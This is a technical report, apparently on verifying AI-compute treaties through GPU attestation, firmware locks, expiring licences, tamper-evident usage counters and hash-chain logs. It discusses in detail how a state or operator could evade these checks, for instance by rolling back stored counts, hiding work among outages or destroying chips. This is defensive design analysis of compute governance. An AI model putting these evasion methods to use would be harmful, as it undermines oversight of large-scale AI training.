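| One random challenge a day to each GPU | 900,000 | About 2,070 missed answers |
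| 299 random challenges to the whole cluster | 299 | 0.7 missed answers |
| 29 random challenges to the whole cluster | 29 | 0.07 missed answers |

A heartbeat reveals every outage, and the verifier has to investigate or excuse each one. A small number of random challenges will rarely coincide with an outage, but they are very likely to catch an operator who keeps chips out of confidential mode 10% of the time.

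The verifier can also allow for a few missed answers, so that it doesn't have to decide whether each unresponsive GPU was really broken. Suppose it sends 60 challenges in 90 days and raises an alarm only after three go unanswered. If honest outages take up 1% of GPU-hours, an honest operator has about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm. An operator with the same outages who also spends 10% of GPU-hours in ordinary mode has about a 97% chance. The allowance roughly doubles the number of challenges, from 29 to 60.

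Carpent and colleagues faced a similar problem with devices that sometimes have to abort a measurement to do urgent work. Malware could abort every measurement and claim that each interruption was legitimate. They suggest letting the device retry within a longer window, but concede that the verifier will need outside information or a fixed policy to judge whether the interruptions were legitimate.

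Software updates cause a different kind of false alarm, in which the answer arrives on time but contains an unexpected measurement. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment in which unplanned operating-system updates made honest machines fail Keylime's checks. The experiment also revealed five ways an attacker could evade the file measurements. A treaty could prevent most of these false alarms by requiring operators to announce updates in advance, so the verifier can add the new reference values.

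An operator could still hide a small amount of work among its normal outages. If honest clusters lose about 1% of their GPU-hours, counting missed answers won't reliably expose an operator who diverts another 1% to hidden work. Over 90 days, that would allow about 3.1×10^23 operations on the 10,000-GPU cluster, or 3% of the EU threshold. To catch more of this work, the verifier would have to inspect some of the servers that the operator reported as broken. Salpekar and colleagues traced 23% of interruptions to the GPUs' main memory, and repairing such a fault may leave evidence, such as a replaced part or a memory channel that NVIDIA's diagnostics have permanently disabled.

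## Making attestation mandatory through firmware locks and licences

Random challenges can detect a GPU that fails to answer, but an operator could still put its whole cluster in ordinary mode, ignore every challenge and accept the penalty. Mandatory attestation is meant to prevent this, but the term covers several kinds of proposal. A law or treaty could require the operator to supply attestation reports. The manufacturer could lock the chip in the attested state. Or the chip could need a licence that expires, and slow down or stop unless the operator supplies the evidence needed for a new one.

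### A legal duty to answer

Governments could make it a legal duty to provide an attestation report whenever asked, without changing any chips. A missing report would then be a violation in itself, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove what the GPU had been doing. H100s apparently can't produce a report in ordinary mode, so the law would in effect require keeping them in confidential mode, but Blackwell GPUs could produce one in either mode.

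The duty works only if the operator fears the penalty. The 10,000-GPU cluster needs 29 days to reach the EU threshold, and a court or treaty body would probably take longer to act. A company that wants to keep doing business in the country still has a strong reason to comply, but the penalty may not deter a state that has decided to break a treaty for the sake of one model.

### US measures cover location, not use

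The Chip Security Act is the US proposal closest to a mandatory on-chip mechanism. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the annual defense bill. It was not yet law as of December 5.

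In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a full text of the Act for the House version of the defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final wording may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It could be an on-site audit, a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, or a periodic "attestation", which here means a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a signed report from the chip. None of the three would show a GPU's mode or what it had computed.

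The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, but it does not prohibit the department from doing either. Later assessments could examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use", so a future Commerce Secretary might try to go further. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the program would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031, which would not pay for checking the workloads of large clusters.

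A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 concerns who rents the chips. Overseas data centers need a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale in earlier US export rules, so if the new rule uses the same scale, the limit is about 760 H100s. This kind of licence is a permission for a business, and the chips don't check it.

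On November 30, NVIDIA said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It can also collect signed reports from Blackwell GPUs, so some operators will soon have to run software capable of attestation. NVIDIA's stated purpose, however, is to combat smuggling.

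### Removing the off option

NVIDIA could lock the chip into confidential mode by releasing firmware that ignores the mode bits in the EEPROM and always starts in that mode. The verifier would then no longer depend on the operator's choice of mode. The operator could not run a modified version that restores the off option, because secure boot allows only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

Older firmware carries that signature too, so the operator could reinstall it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection, which prevents this. The chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware with a lower one. If version 13 removed the off option and raised the stored number, version 12 would no longer boot. The host can write the mode bits, but it must not be able to write this number. A drawback is that owners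 who find a serious bug in version 13 can't go back to version 12 while they wait for a fix.

A fuse, a tiny element in the chip that cannot be restored once blown, would be a more permanent lock. If the fuse were blown, the chip's read-only boot code could block ordinary mode for the rest of the chip's life. The check would have to be in that read-only code, because the manufacturer could remove it from ordinary firmware by signing a new version. NVIDIA could therefore add this lock to future chips, but not to existing ones unless their boot code already checks for such a fuse.

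With either lock, a single attestation report would establish that a GPU is in confidential mode and will stay there, provided the report shows firmware that can't leave that mode and rollback protection keeps that firmware in place. This would hold until the manufacturer signed a version that lifts the lock. The verifier would need far fewer challenges to check the mode, but it still wouldn't know what the GPUs had run.

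Locks can also fail. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to get around verification features built into AI chips until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. A treaty that relied on a lock would need a way to repair it quickly, so someone would need the power to sign new firmware.

### Who holds the signing key

Whoever can sign a GPU's firmware can also remove the lock. NVIDIA, an American company, can sign the firmware for its GPUs, which is awkward for a treaty between the United States and China. A Chinese operator might fear an update that spied on its work or disabled its chips, and a Chinese verifier might fear that American labs had received firmware that restored ordinary mode. That firmware would produce an unfamiliar measurement, but only in a report made while it was installed.

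Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can approve an update. Three parties could then collude to lift the lock in secret, or block a security patch by refusing to approve it. Requiring all five approvals would stop any smaller group from lifting the lock, but it would also let any one party block an urgent patch.

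Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval requirements for different kinds of update, which eases the problem. Three signatures might be enough for a patch that doesn't change the lock, while a change to the lock would need all five. The parties would then have to confirm that a patch doesn't change the lock. That is difficult with proprietary firmware, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want an open-source design that outsiders can audit.

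### Attestation in every mode

Making confidential mode compulsory would slow down honest operators, and large training jobs would lose the direct path between GPU memory and the network. The verifier needs evidence but doesn't need the operator's work to be secret, so the firmware could let operators choose any mode and sign reports in all of them, with no setting to turn the reports off.

Blackwell GPUs are already close to mandatory attestation, but the operator can stop the Fleet Intelligence agent that collects their reports. The firmware would have to produce reports without the agent, or disable the GPU if nobody collected them. H100s would need new firmware to sign reports in ordinary mode, and NVIDIA hasn't documented whether the hardware would allow it.

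A verifier would learn less about the work from reports made in ordinary mode. In confidential mode, firewalls stop the host from changing GPU memory, so trusted software in the virtual machine can hash a program with some assurance that the same program will run. In ordinary mode, without the firewalls, the host could replace the program after the software hashed it. The verifier would know the mode and firmware for every hour, but would need other evidence of what the GPU computed.

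This still looks like the better rule for large training clusters, where honest operators have the best reasons to use ordinary mode. It would extend attestation to the time they now leave unattested, although the work done in that time might remain unmeasured.

### Licences that expire

A treaty verifier, unlike the hospital, has nothing to withhold unless the chip depends on it for something, such as a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator would renew it only after auditors had received evidence that the chips were used according to the rules.

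In offline licensing, the authorization is a signed file that the operator can carry to the chip by hand, so the cluster can stay behind an air gap. A 2024 study by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed licensing for exported AI chips. Ansari describes a related design by James Petrie that puts small licence-checking circuits into the chip. Combined with Petrie and Aarne's condition for renewal, it could work like this:

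1. The chip generates a nonce. The operator sends it to the licensing body with signed records of how it has used the chip since the last licence.
2. The licensing body checks the records. If they are in order, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and the amount of computation the chip may do.
3. The operator loads the licence. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its read-only memory, and checks that the nonce is its own, which prevents the operator from using an old licence twice.
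4. The chip adds the permitted amount to its allowance and subtracts from it as it works. When the allowance runs out, the circuits block logic that the chip can't work without.

The licence could instead expire on a date, but then the chip would need a clock that the operator couldn't turn back. An allowance of computation needs no such clock, and undeclared work uses it up too. If the licensing body grants exactly what a declared training job needs, an operator that diverts a tenth of it to a hidden model can't finish the declared job. This works only if the chip counts accurately and keeps its count through resets. The RAND researchers proposed adapting the H100's existing performance counters and letting the licence set their maximum values. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined adversary, because those counters were built for debugging and firmware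 interfaces can access them.

A licence doesn't stop an operator from cheating during its term, so the length of the term matters. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs renewed its licences and then put every chip to forbidden work, it could do the following amount before the chips stopped:

| Length of licence | Operations before the chips stop | Share of the EU threshold | Licences issued in 90 days |
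|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5×10^23 | 3.5% | 900,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4×10^24 | 24% | About 130,000 |
| 30 days | 1.0×10^25 | 104% | 30,000 |
| 90 days | 3.1×10^25 | 311% | 10,000 |

A weekly licence would interrupt a run of this size well before it reached the threshold, if the records revealed the run. Licensing lets the verifier enforce its demand for records, but an operator that could submit false ones would still get its renewals and continue the run.

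Honest operators will also sometimes fail to renew. If one renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, the cluster would lose one GPU per round on average. Losing that chip could halt a training job until the operator replaced it, and a slowed chip would hold back all the others. Operators could reduce the risk by renewing early. If they renewed a seven-day licence every three and a half days, they would have at least three and a half days to correct an error.

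The ready flag in NVIDIA's software resembles a licence check, but the operator can set it by hand and modify the driver, so a licence check would have to be in the GPU's firmware or circuits.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip's licence would be verified before it could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this, citing an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

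### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Firmware licences rely on the security already built into the GPU. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate guarantee processor that monitors the GPU's activity and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from physical tampering. The guarantee processor would have its own firmware and would keep monitoring the GPU even if confidential mode were switched off.

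In their strongest design, an interlock, the processor has direct access to the path along which data enters and leaves the AI chip. It can stop the data if the work breaks a rule, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's internal operation. One way to build it is to replace or modify the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Outside developers might manage this without the chipmaker's help. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through such a processor, and that the processor would be a single point of failure.

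Petrie's licence-checking circuits are small enough that a chip could hold 10,000 of them, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. However, they would be spread across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

A simpler guarantee processor could plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the GPU's memory, but confidential mode's firewalls currently block such reads. NVIDIA would have to make an exception for the processor, or operators would have to run their GPUs in ordinary mode to be monitored.

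Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including this design, among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

### Remote shut-off and its abuse

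NVIDIA opposes any mechanism that could turn off a customer's chip. In an August 2025 statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that such features would help hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. It rejected the comparison with remote phone locking, because a phone's owner controls that feature and can decline it.

The danger depends on the design. A chip that obeyed a shut-off command from the internet would let an attacker stop all of a hospital's or an army's computers at once. An offline licence involves no such command. An attacker who stole the licensing key could issue licences to anyone, which would defeat the controls but wouldn't stop any chips. To stop chips, the attacker would have to keep the licensing body from issuing renewals until the existing licences ran out. Longer licences give operators more time to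 get through such an attack, but also let a cheating operator keep its chips running for longer.

The licensing body could cause the same harm deliberately by refusing renewals to a political rival or a commercial competitor. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For licences, this means that refusing a renewal should take more parties than granting one. If any two of five parties could renew a licence, four would have to refuse before a chip stopped, but any two could also keep a violator's chips running.

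Petrie and Aarne point out that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, because inspectors would discover large-scale tampering. Only guarantees about future use need an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone opens it. A treaty that required only records of past use, and left punishment to governments, could therefore use the guarantee processor without this disabling mechanism.

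NVIDIA's objection is weaker against a mechanism that only reports. According to Foster's account in Newsroom America, NVIDIA representatives told Foster in technical discussions that the company could implement the Chip Security Act's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called those measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA did not confirm Foster's account, but less than three weeks later it made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers.

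### Chips already sold

A firmware lock or licence could reach chips already in data centers, but only if their owners installed it. The verifier could demand a report showing the new version from each chip and count any chip without one as unattested. Some chips may not be secure enough for this, and Baker and colleagues warn that they may need replacing.

New hardware would take years to replace the old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, protected chips would replace older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Retrofitted devices could arrive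 sooner, but an attacker could separate them from the GPU more easily.

### Repair and development

A firmware lock without exceptions would make honest work harder, because engineers need to profile programs and technicians need to diagnose faulty chips. Petrie and Aarne include both needs in their design goals. They say that the system should not significantly impede debugging, and that it should allow regular maintenance or tolerate partial hardware failure.

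The simplest exception is a small set of unlocked GPUs that the verifier knows by serial number. If an operator kept 100 of its 10,000 GPUs unlocked for development and used them all for undeclared work, it could perform about 3.1×10^23 operations in 90 days, or 3% of the EU threshold. A treaty concerned with the largest models could accept that. Repairs need a different rule, because any of the 10,000 GPUs might break. The manufacturer could issue a signed permission that unlocked one named chip for a few days, and the chip could keep a permanent record of the unlocking. The verifier could then compare the number of chips unlocked for repair with the number of faults it expected.

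## Tamper-evident counters of use

If a chip permanently records each time it leaves confidential mode, its owner can still switch the mode off, but the switch can be detected later. The simplest such record is a monotonic counter, a stored number that the hardware allows to increase but never decrease. Suppose the H100 in the example of the two Mondays had added one to such a counter for every second it spent in ordinary mode, and had included the value in each signed report. The second report would have shown about 603,600 seconds more than the first.

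A counter also works behind an air gap, because the verifier wouldn't have needed a connection to the GPU during that week. However, the verifier learns of the absence only at the next report, and how much it learns depends on what the chip counts: resets, time outside the approved state, total powered time, or operations.

### Counting resets

A GPU has to reset to change mode, so a count of resets would include every switch. But the standard boot-count claim doesn't distinguish mode switches from routine restarts. Firmware could fix this by keeping a separate count for each mode. If the count of boots into ordinary mode stayed the same between two reports, the GPU was never in that mode during that time. A cloud company that resets its GPUs every day could then show that it had always reset them into confidential mode.

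If the count rose by one, the verifier would know that the GPU had left confidential mode once, but not whether it had left for four minutes of profiling or three weeks of training.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to detect an interruption without permanent storage. The verifier sends the chip an encrypted password when it boots, and the chip keeps the password in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. The chip can return the password later only if it has had power the whole time. If it can't, it has lost power at least once, and the verifier has no evidence of what it did afterward.

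### Timing work outside the approved state

Baker and colleagues also suggest a hardware counter that rises on every clock cycle a chip runs without properly signed firmware. The circuit has to do the counting because nobody can rely on unapproved firmware to record its own running time.

The counter would detect a firmware swap but miss a change of mode. A GPU in ordinary mode still runs firmware signed by NVIDIA, so the counter would stay at zero through a week of undeclared training. A treaty would have to define the approved state more narrowly, as approved firmware running in confidential mode, and the circuit would have to check both the firmware and the mode.

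With that change, the counter would give an upper bound on how much work the operator could have hidden outside confidential mode. If the GPU spent *T* seconds outside the mode and can perform at most *R* operations per second, it performed at most *R* × *T* operations in that time. It may have performed far fewer, because the counter would also rise while the GPU was idle. The counter would not rise for unmeasured work done inside confidential mode.

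Clock cycles are a better unit than seconds for this purpose because the cycle count stays in proportion to the GPU's work when its clock speed changes. A counter of seconds would miss overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed. Baker and colleagues note that any record based on time needs a way to detect or counteract overclocking. At a minimum, the verifier should calculate *R* from the highest speed that engineers can make the chip sustain.

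The verifier may also be unable to trust the published specifications if the chip's designer sides with the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip's performance with known chips' performance. For a more exact answer, inspectors could scan the silicon to find how many operations it performs per cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

### Total powered time

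A counter of total powered time rises whenever the chip has power, so its circuit doesn't have to judge what state the chip is in. By itself, it can show only how long the GPU could have been working. It becomes more useful beside a second counter that rises only in confidential mode:

hours outside confidential mode = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

*P* is total powered hours, *C* is total hours in confidential mode, and the subscripts refer to the earlier and later reports.

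This arrangement has an advantage over directly counting hours outside the mode, because an operator hiding work would want to suppress that count. The operator has no reason to suppress *C*, since each hour missing from it looks like another hour spent outside the mode. The approved firmware is also running whenever *C* should rise. Only *P* has to keep rising when the operator would prefer that it didn't, and *P* needs the simplest circuit of all.

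### Counting operations

An operations counter would distinguish a busy GPU from an idle one. If an engineer left a GPU in ordinary mode over a weekend and ran nothing on it, a time counter would record 48 hours that looked suspicious, but an operations counter would barely move.

The count would not identify the work, because a GPU does the same kinds of matrix multiplication to train a forbidden model as to serve a permitted one. The counter would also need a separate total for each number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

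The RAND researchers proposed adapting GPUs' existing performance counters for licences. But NVIDIA disables all of these counters in confidential mode, so an operator that stayed in that mode to comply with a treaty would have no count of operations to show.

NVIDIA could perhaps let the firmware read the counters internally and release only a monthly total. An attacker needs many readings close together to reconstruct a program, and would learn little from a monthly total beyond how busy the GPU had been. Operators might still object, since their total use of computing power is commercially sensitive.

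### One month of 720 hours

Suppose an H100 spends 610 hours of a 30-day month in confidential mode, 60 in ordinary mode, and 50 without power. The verifier receives one valid report at the start of the month and another at the end.

| What the chip counts and signs | What the verifier can conclude about the month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The GPU could have been in ordinary mode for nearly all 720 hours |
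| 5 boots into ordinary mode | The GPU left confidential mode 5 times, possibly for nearly all 720 hours |
| 670 powered hours | The GPU could have worked outside confidential mode for at most 670 hours |
| 670 powered hours, 610 of them in confidential mode | The GPU was outside confidential mode for 60 hours and had no power for 50 |
| 10^19 operations in ordinary mode | The GPU did no more than this outside confidential mode, however long it was there |

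An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 60 hours at peak output comes to 2.2×10^20 operations. If that figure were the same for all 10,000 GPUs in the cluster, the limit would be 2.2×10^24 operations, or 22% of the EU threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would be about 43%.

No real training job runs at peak speed. At the 4×10^14 useful operations per second assumed throughout for this cluster, 60 hours would allow 8.6×10^23 operations, or about 9% of the threshold. Without counters, the verifier would have to allow for 720 hours at that rate, or 104% of the threshold. At 60 hours a month, the operator would need almost a year to reach the threshold.

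The verifier still doesn't know what the GPUs did in the 60 hours. They may have run profiling tools, a declared job that needed the faster network path, or part of a forbidden model's training. If the GPUs had been mostly idle, an operations counter would lower the estimate of the most forbidden training they could have done, but it also wouldn't identify the work. The 610 hours in confidential mode could include unmeasured work too.

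The 50 unpowered hours are the least certain part of the account. A GPU can't count while it has no power, so the verifier gets this figure by subtracting the 670 hours on the powered-time counter from the 720 hours on its own clock. If the operator could pause that counter, hidden work would look like time with the power off. All 110 hours outside confidential mode would then be in doubt, enough for about 16% of the EU threshold at the realistic rate. An electricity meter outside the chip could help check whether the GPUs were off.

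Counters would let a treaty give operators an allowance of time in ordinary mode instead of a list of unlocked GPUs. For example, each of the 10,000 GPUs could run in ordinary mode for 7.2 hours a month, the same total as leaving 100 of them unlocked all month. Engineers could then profile their code on any machine.

A dishonest operator might destroy chips with incriminating counters and report them as hardware failures. The verifier could discourage this by assuming that a chip with no final reading worked outside confidential mode all month. If 2% of the GPUs failed in a month, the low end of the range IBM reported, this assumption would add 144,000 GPU-hours, or about 2% of the EU threshold. Honest operators could reduce that figure by handing over the broken boards, since the memory that holds the count may still work.

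### Where to keep the count

The GPU needs to store the count somewhere that survives a reset and a loss of power. Baker and colleagues suggest fuses or another kind of on-chip storage whose value can only increase. They add that the chip could let only trusted system software change the count, as extra protection.

Fuses are very hard to tamper with, but if each fuse records one step, a GPU that runs for five years would need 43,800 of them to count its hours. Fuses are better suited to counting rare events, such as boots into ordinary mode. Once the last fuse had blown, the chip would have to block any further boot into ordinary mode. Otherwise, the operator could keep using that mode without adding to the count.

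Flash memory can hold much larger numbers, but the chip or somebody with access to the board can rewrite it. In an attack called a rollback, an operator could copy the flash just after one report and restore the copy just before the next. A keyed checksum would stop the operator from inventing a value, but it wouldn't stop a rollback, because the old value has a valid checksum. Blowing a fuse for every 100 hours of use wouldn't help either, because the operator could restore the flash each time the count approached the next hundred.

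A separate security chip can solve the problem if it has its own monotonic counter, which can only go up. The GPU and the security chip would also have to authenticate each other. Otherwise, the operator could replace the security chip with one that reports a false count.

Overflow is easier to prevent. A counter that reaches its maximum starts again from zero, and Baker and colleagues specify that theirs should be too large for this to happen. At 2 gigahertz, a 32-bit counter of clock cycles would overflow in about two seconds, and a 64-bit one in about 290 years. A 32-bit counter of seconds would last 136 years.

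Power loss is a bigger problem. Flash wears out after a limited number of writes, so firmware can't save the count every second for years. If it saved the count every ten minutes, an operator could cut the power after nine minutes, and those nine minutes would go unrecorded. The firmware could instead add ten minutes to the stored total before each ten-minute period begins. A sudden power cut would then make the count too high rather than too low. For a job with 27 restarts in ten days, like the one at ByteDance, the count would be at most four and a half hours too high, even if every restart cut the power without warning.

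When a verifier asks for a report, the chip has to read the current count and sign it together with the nonce. If the count came from a separate unsigned file, or the signature didn't cover both numbers, the operator could combine last month's count with today's nonce.

The counting firmware needs the same rollback protection as a firmware lock, and whoever holds the signing key could likewise switch the counting off. Hardware that increments the counter without firmware would avoid this risk, but it could only be built into new chips.

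### Precedents in TPMs and Intel processors

The TPM security chips in many servers already sign counts of this kind. As Oliver (2018) described on a mailing list for TPM software, a quote from a TPM includes its clock information, so the verifier receives the counts in the same signed statement as the TPM's measurements. Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)*, a manual page for a tool that reads a TPM's clock, defines the fields in the clock information, and iPXE's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO Struct Reference* gives their sizes.

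Intel built a usage meter that is closer to what a treaty would need. Its On Demand program sold server CPUs with some accelerators switched off, and customers could pay to activate them, either for a one-time fee or according to use. To bill for use, Intel had the CPU keep a "meter certificate", whose format is published in the program's documentation (Intel, 2022).

| Device | Field | What it records | Size |
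|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Clock | Milliseconds with power since the last clear | 64 bits |
| TPM | Reset count | Resets since the last clear | 32 bits |
| TPM | Restart count | Lesser restarts since the last reset or clear | 32 bits |
| TPM | Safe | Whether the clock is at least as high as every value reported before | Yes or no |
| Intel CPU | Processor number | Which CPU the record belongs to | 64 bits |
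| Intel CPU | Counter unit | Length of one tick, normally 1,000 milliseconds | 32 bits |
| Intel CPU | Master reference counter | Ticks with power, always rising | 32 bits |
| Intel CPU | Feature counter | Ticks for one paid feature | 32 bits for each feature |

After a sudden power loss, a TPM may resume from an older saved clock value. A "no" in its "safe" field lets the verifier know that the clock may be repeating times it has already reported.

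The TPM's counts have two weaknesses for a treaty. First, an ordinary administrative command, clearing the TPM, sets them back to zero. A verifier would notice if the reset count had fallen since last month, but the operator could keep rebooting the server until the count was back to its earlier value. Second, the TPM counts only its own resets. An operator can reset a GPU into ordinary mode without rebooting the server, so the TPM's reset count could stay the same through a week of undeclared work.

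Intel's master counter and feature counters correspond to *P* and *C* in the formula for hours outside confidential mode. If a GPU had the same meter and treated confidential mode as a feature, the example month would add 2,412,000 ticks to the master counter and 2,196,000 to the feature counter. The difference is 216,000 seconds, or 60 hours outside confidential mode.

The verifier can check Intel's figures through SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs also use. The CPU hashes the region of permanent memory that stores the meter certificate and signs the hash on request. A verifier with the certificate can hash it and compare the two hashes. NVIDIA could add a similar record to its GPU reports, but its verification software would have to treat that record differently from the others because a count has no fixed reference value.

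Intel's design also accounts for wear on the CPU's permanent memory. Flags warn when the memory reaches 50, 75 and 90% of its update limit. According to a Linux kernel patch by Box (2024), the CPU updates its attestable meter data only every eight hours, or about 1,100 times a year, compared with more than 31 million times if it updated every second. The patch also let software read the current values between updates, but without attestation. Intel did not specify what happens to data on use since the last update if the power fails. If the CPU lost that data, an operator could keep its use off the meter by cutting the power every seven hours.

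The program seems to be over. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that Intel had archived the program's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the related documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying a second time for circuits already in the chips they had bought. They objected to the price, not the metering, so their complaint isn't evidence against using a meter for verification. But Intel designed the meter to bill businesses, not to withstand a state that owns the servers and has months to attack them.

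### What existing NVIDIA GPUs could count

NVIDIA's GPUs already keep some totals through a reset by storing them in the InfoROM, a permanent memory on the GPU's board. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, every product with an InfoROM can report how many seconds in total it has had the driver loaded. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) calls this field "timeRun". In the example month, it would rise by somewhat less than 670 hours, since the driver isn't loaded while the GPU starts up.

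The InfoROM also holds lifetime counts of memory errors, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*. NVIDIA no longer supports clearing these counts on Ampere GPUs (the generation before Hopper) or newer ones. These counts don't measure use, but the change shows that NVIDIA can remove the ordinary way for an owner to reset a counter.

A verifier can't yet rely on the driver time. Software reads it through a separate function from the one that fetches the attestation report, and NVIDIA doesn't list it among the report's contents. NVIDIA's tools check the InfoROM with checksums, which catch accidental damage, but someone who changes the data can calculate a new checksum unless it depends on a secret key.

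Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging.

Counters can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes an H100 that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected memory errors, the largest number 64 bits can hold. The cause was a miscalculation that a new driver package fixed. A treaty would need a procedure for such cases, or a software bug could make an honest operator look like a serious violator.

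NVIDIA could probably add a basic counter to existing H100s through a firmware update. The H100's signed firmware already reads the stored mode at every boot, so it could keep a separate total for each mode. It could store the total for ordinary mode and include it in the next report from confidential mode, so the chip wouldn't have to sign anything in ordinary mode.

The difficult part is storing the total. NVIDIA would have to prevent the host from changing it in the InfoROM, and hasn't documented whether the hardware allows that. NVIDIA's diagnostics can already program some fuses on Hopper GPUs after sale, to disable faulty memory channels. If enough spare fuses exist, the firmware could use them to count boots into ordinary mode, though probably not the hours spent in it.

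Even a well-designed update might not stop an operator from connecting equipment to the board and restoring an old copy of the InfoROM. If this took 15 minutes per GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 2,500 hours of labor before each inspection, unless the operator built the equipment into every server. Inspectors could look for such equipment and put tamper-evident seals over the memory chips.

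## Append-only logs of modes and workloads

A counter could show that a GPU spent 60 hours of a month in ordinary mode, but not when those hours fell or what the GPU ran in the rest of the month. A log could record every boot with its mode, every model loaded and every report signed. A chip has little protected storage, so the operator would keep the log on its own disks, and the verifier would need a way to detect changes to it. An append-only log uses hashes for this. The chip can add entries at the end, but if someone deletes or changes an earlier entry, a later check fails.

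### A chain of hashes

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain. The chip joins each new entry *e*_i to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

*h*_i = H(*h*_(i−1) ‖ *e*_i)

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries and their order, so the chip has to protect only the latest hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, that hash takes up 32 bytes.

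The runtime registers in Intel's TDX work the same way, but each virtual machine gets its own new set. A log of modes needs a value that survives the GPU's resets. The hard part, as with a counter, is storing that value where the operator can't restore an older copy.

When the verifier asks for a report, the chip signs the latest hash together with the number of entries and the verifier's nonce. Without the nonce, an operator could cut off the last few entries and present a hash that the chip had signed before writing them, and the shortened log would still be a valid chain.

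### Removing one mode change

Suppose the H100 in the two-Mondays example had kept a log with five entries. If the operator deleted entry 2, which recorded the boot into ordinary mode, and handed over the other four, entry 3 would look like a routine reset between customers.

| Entry | Event | Hash in the chip | Verifier's calculation without entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 9:00: signs a report | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) | *h*₁ |
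| 2 | Monday 9:10: boots in ordinary mode | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) | Missing |
| 3 | Next Monday 8:50: boots in confidential mode | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) | *x*₃ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₃) |
| 4 | 8:55: loads the declared model | *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *e*₄) | *x*₄ = H(*x*₃ ‖ *e*₄) |
| 5 | 9:00: receives a new nonce for a report | *h*₅ = H(*h*₄ ‖ *e*₅) | *x*₅ = H(*x*₄ ‖ *e*₅) |

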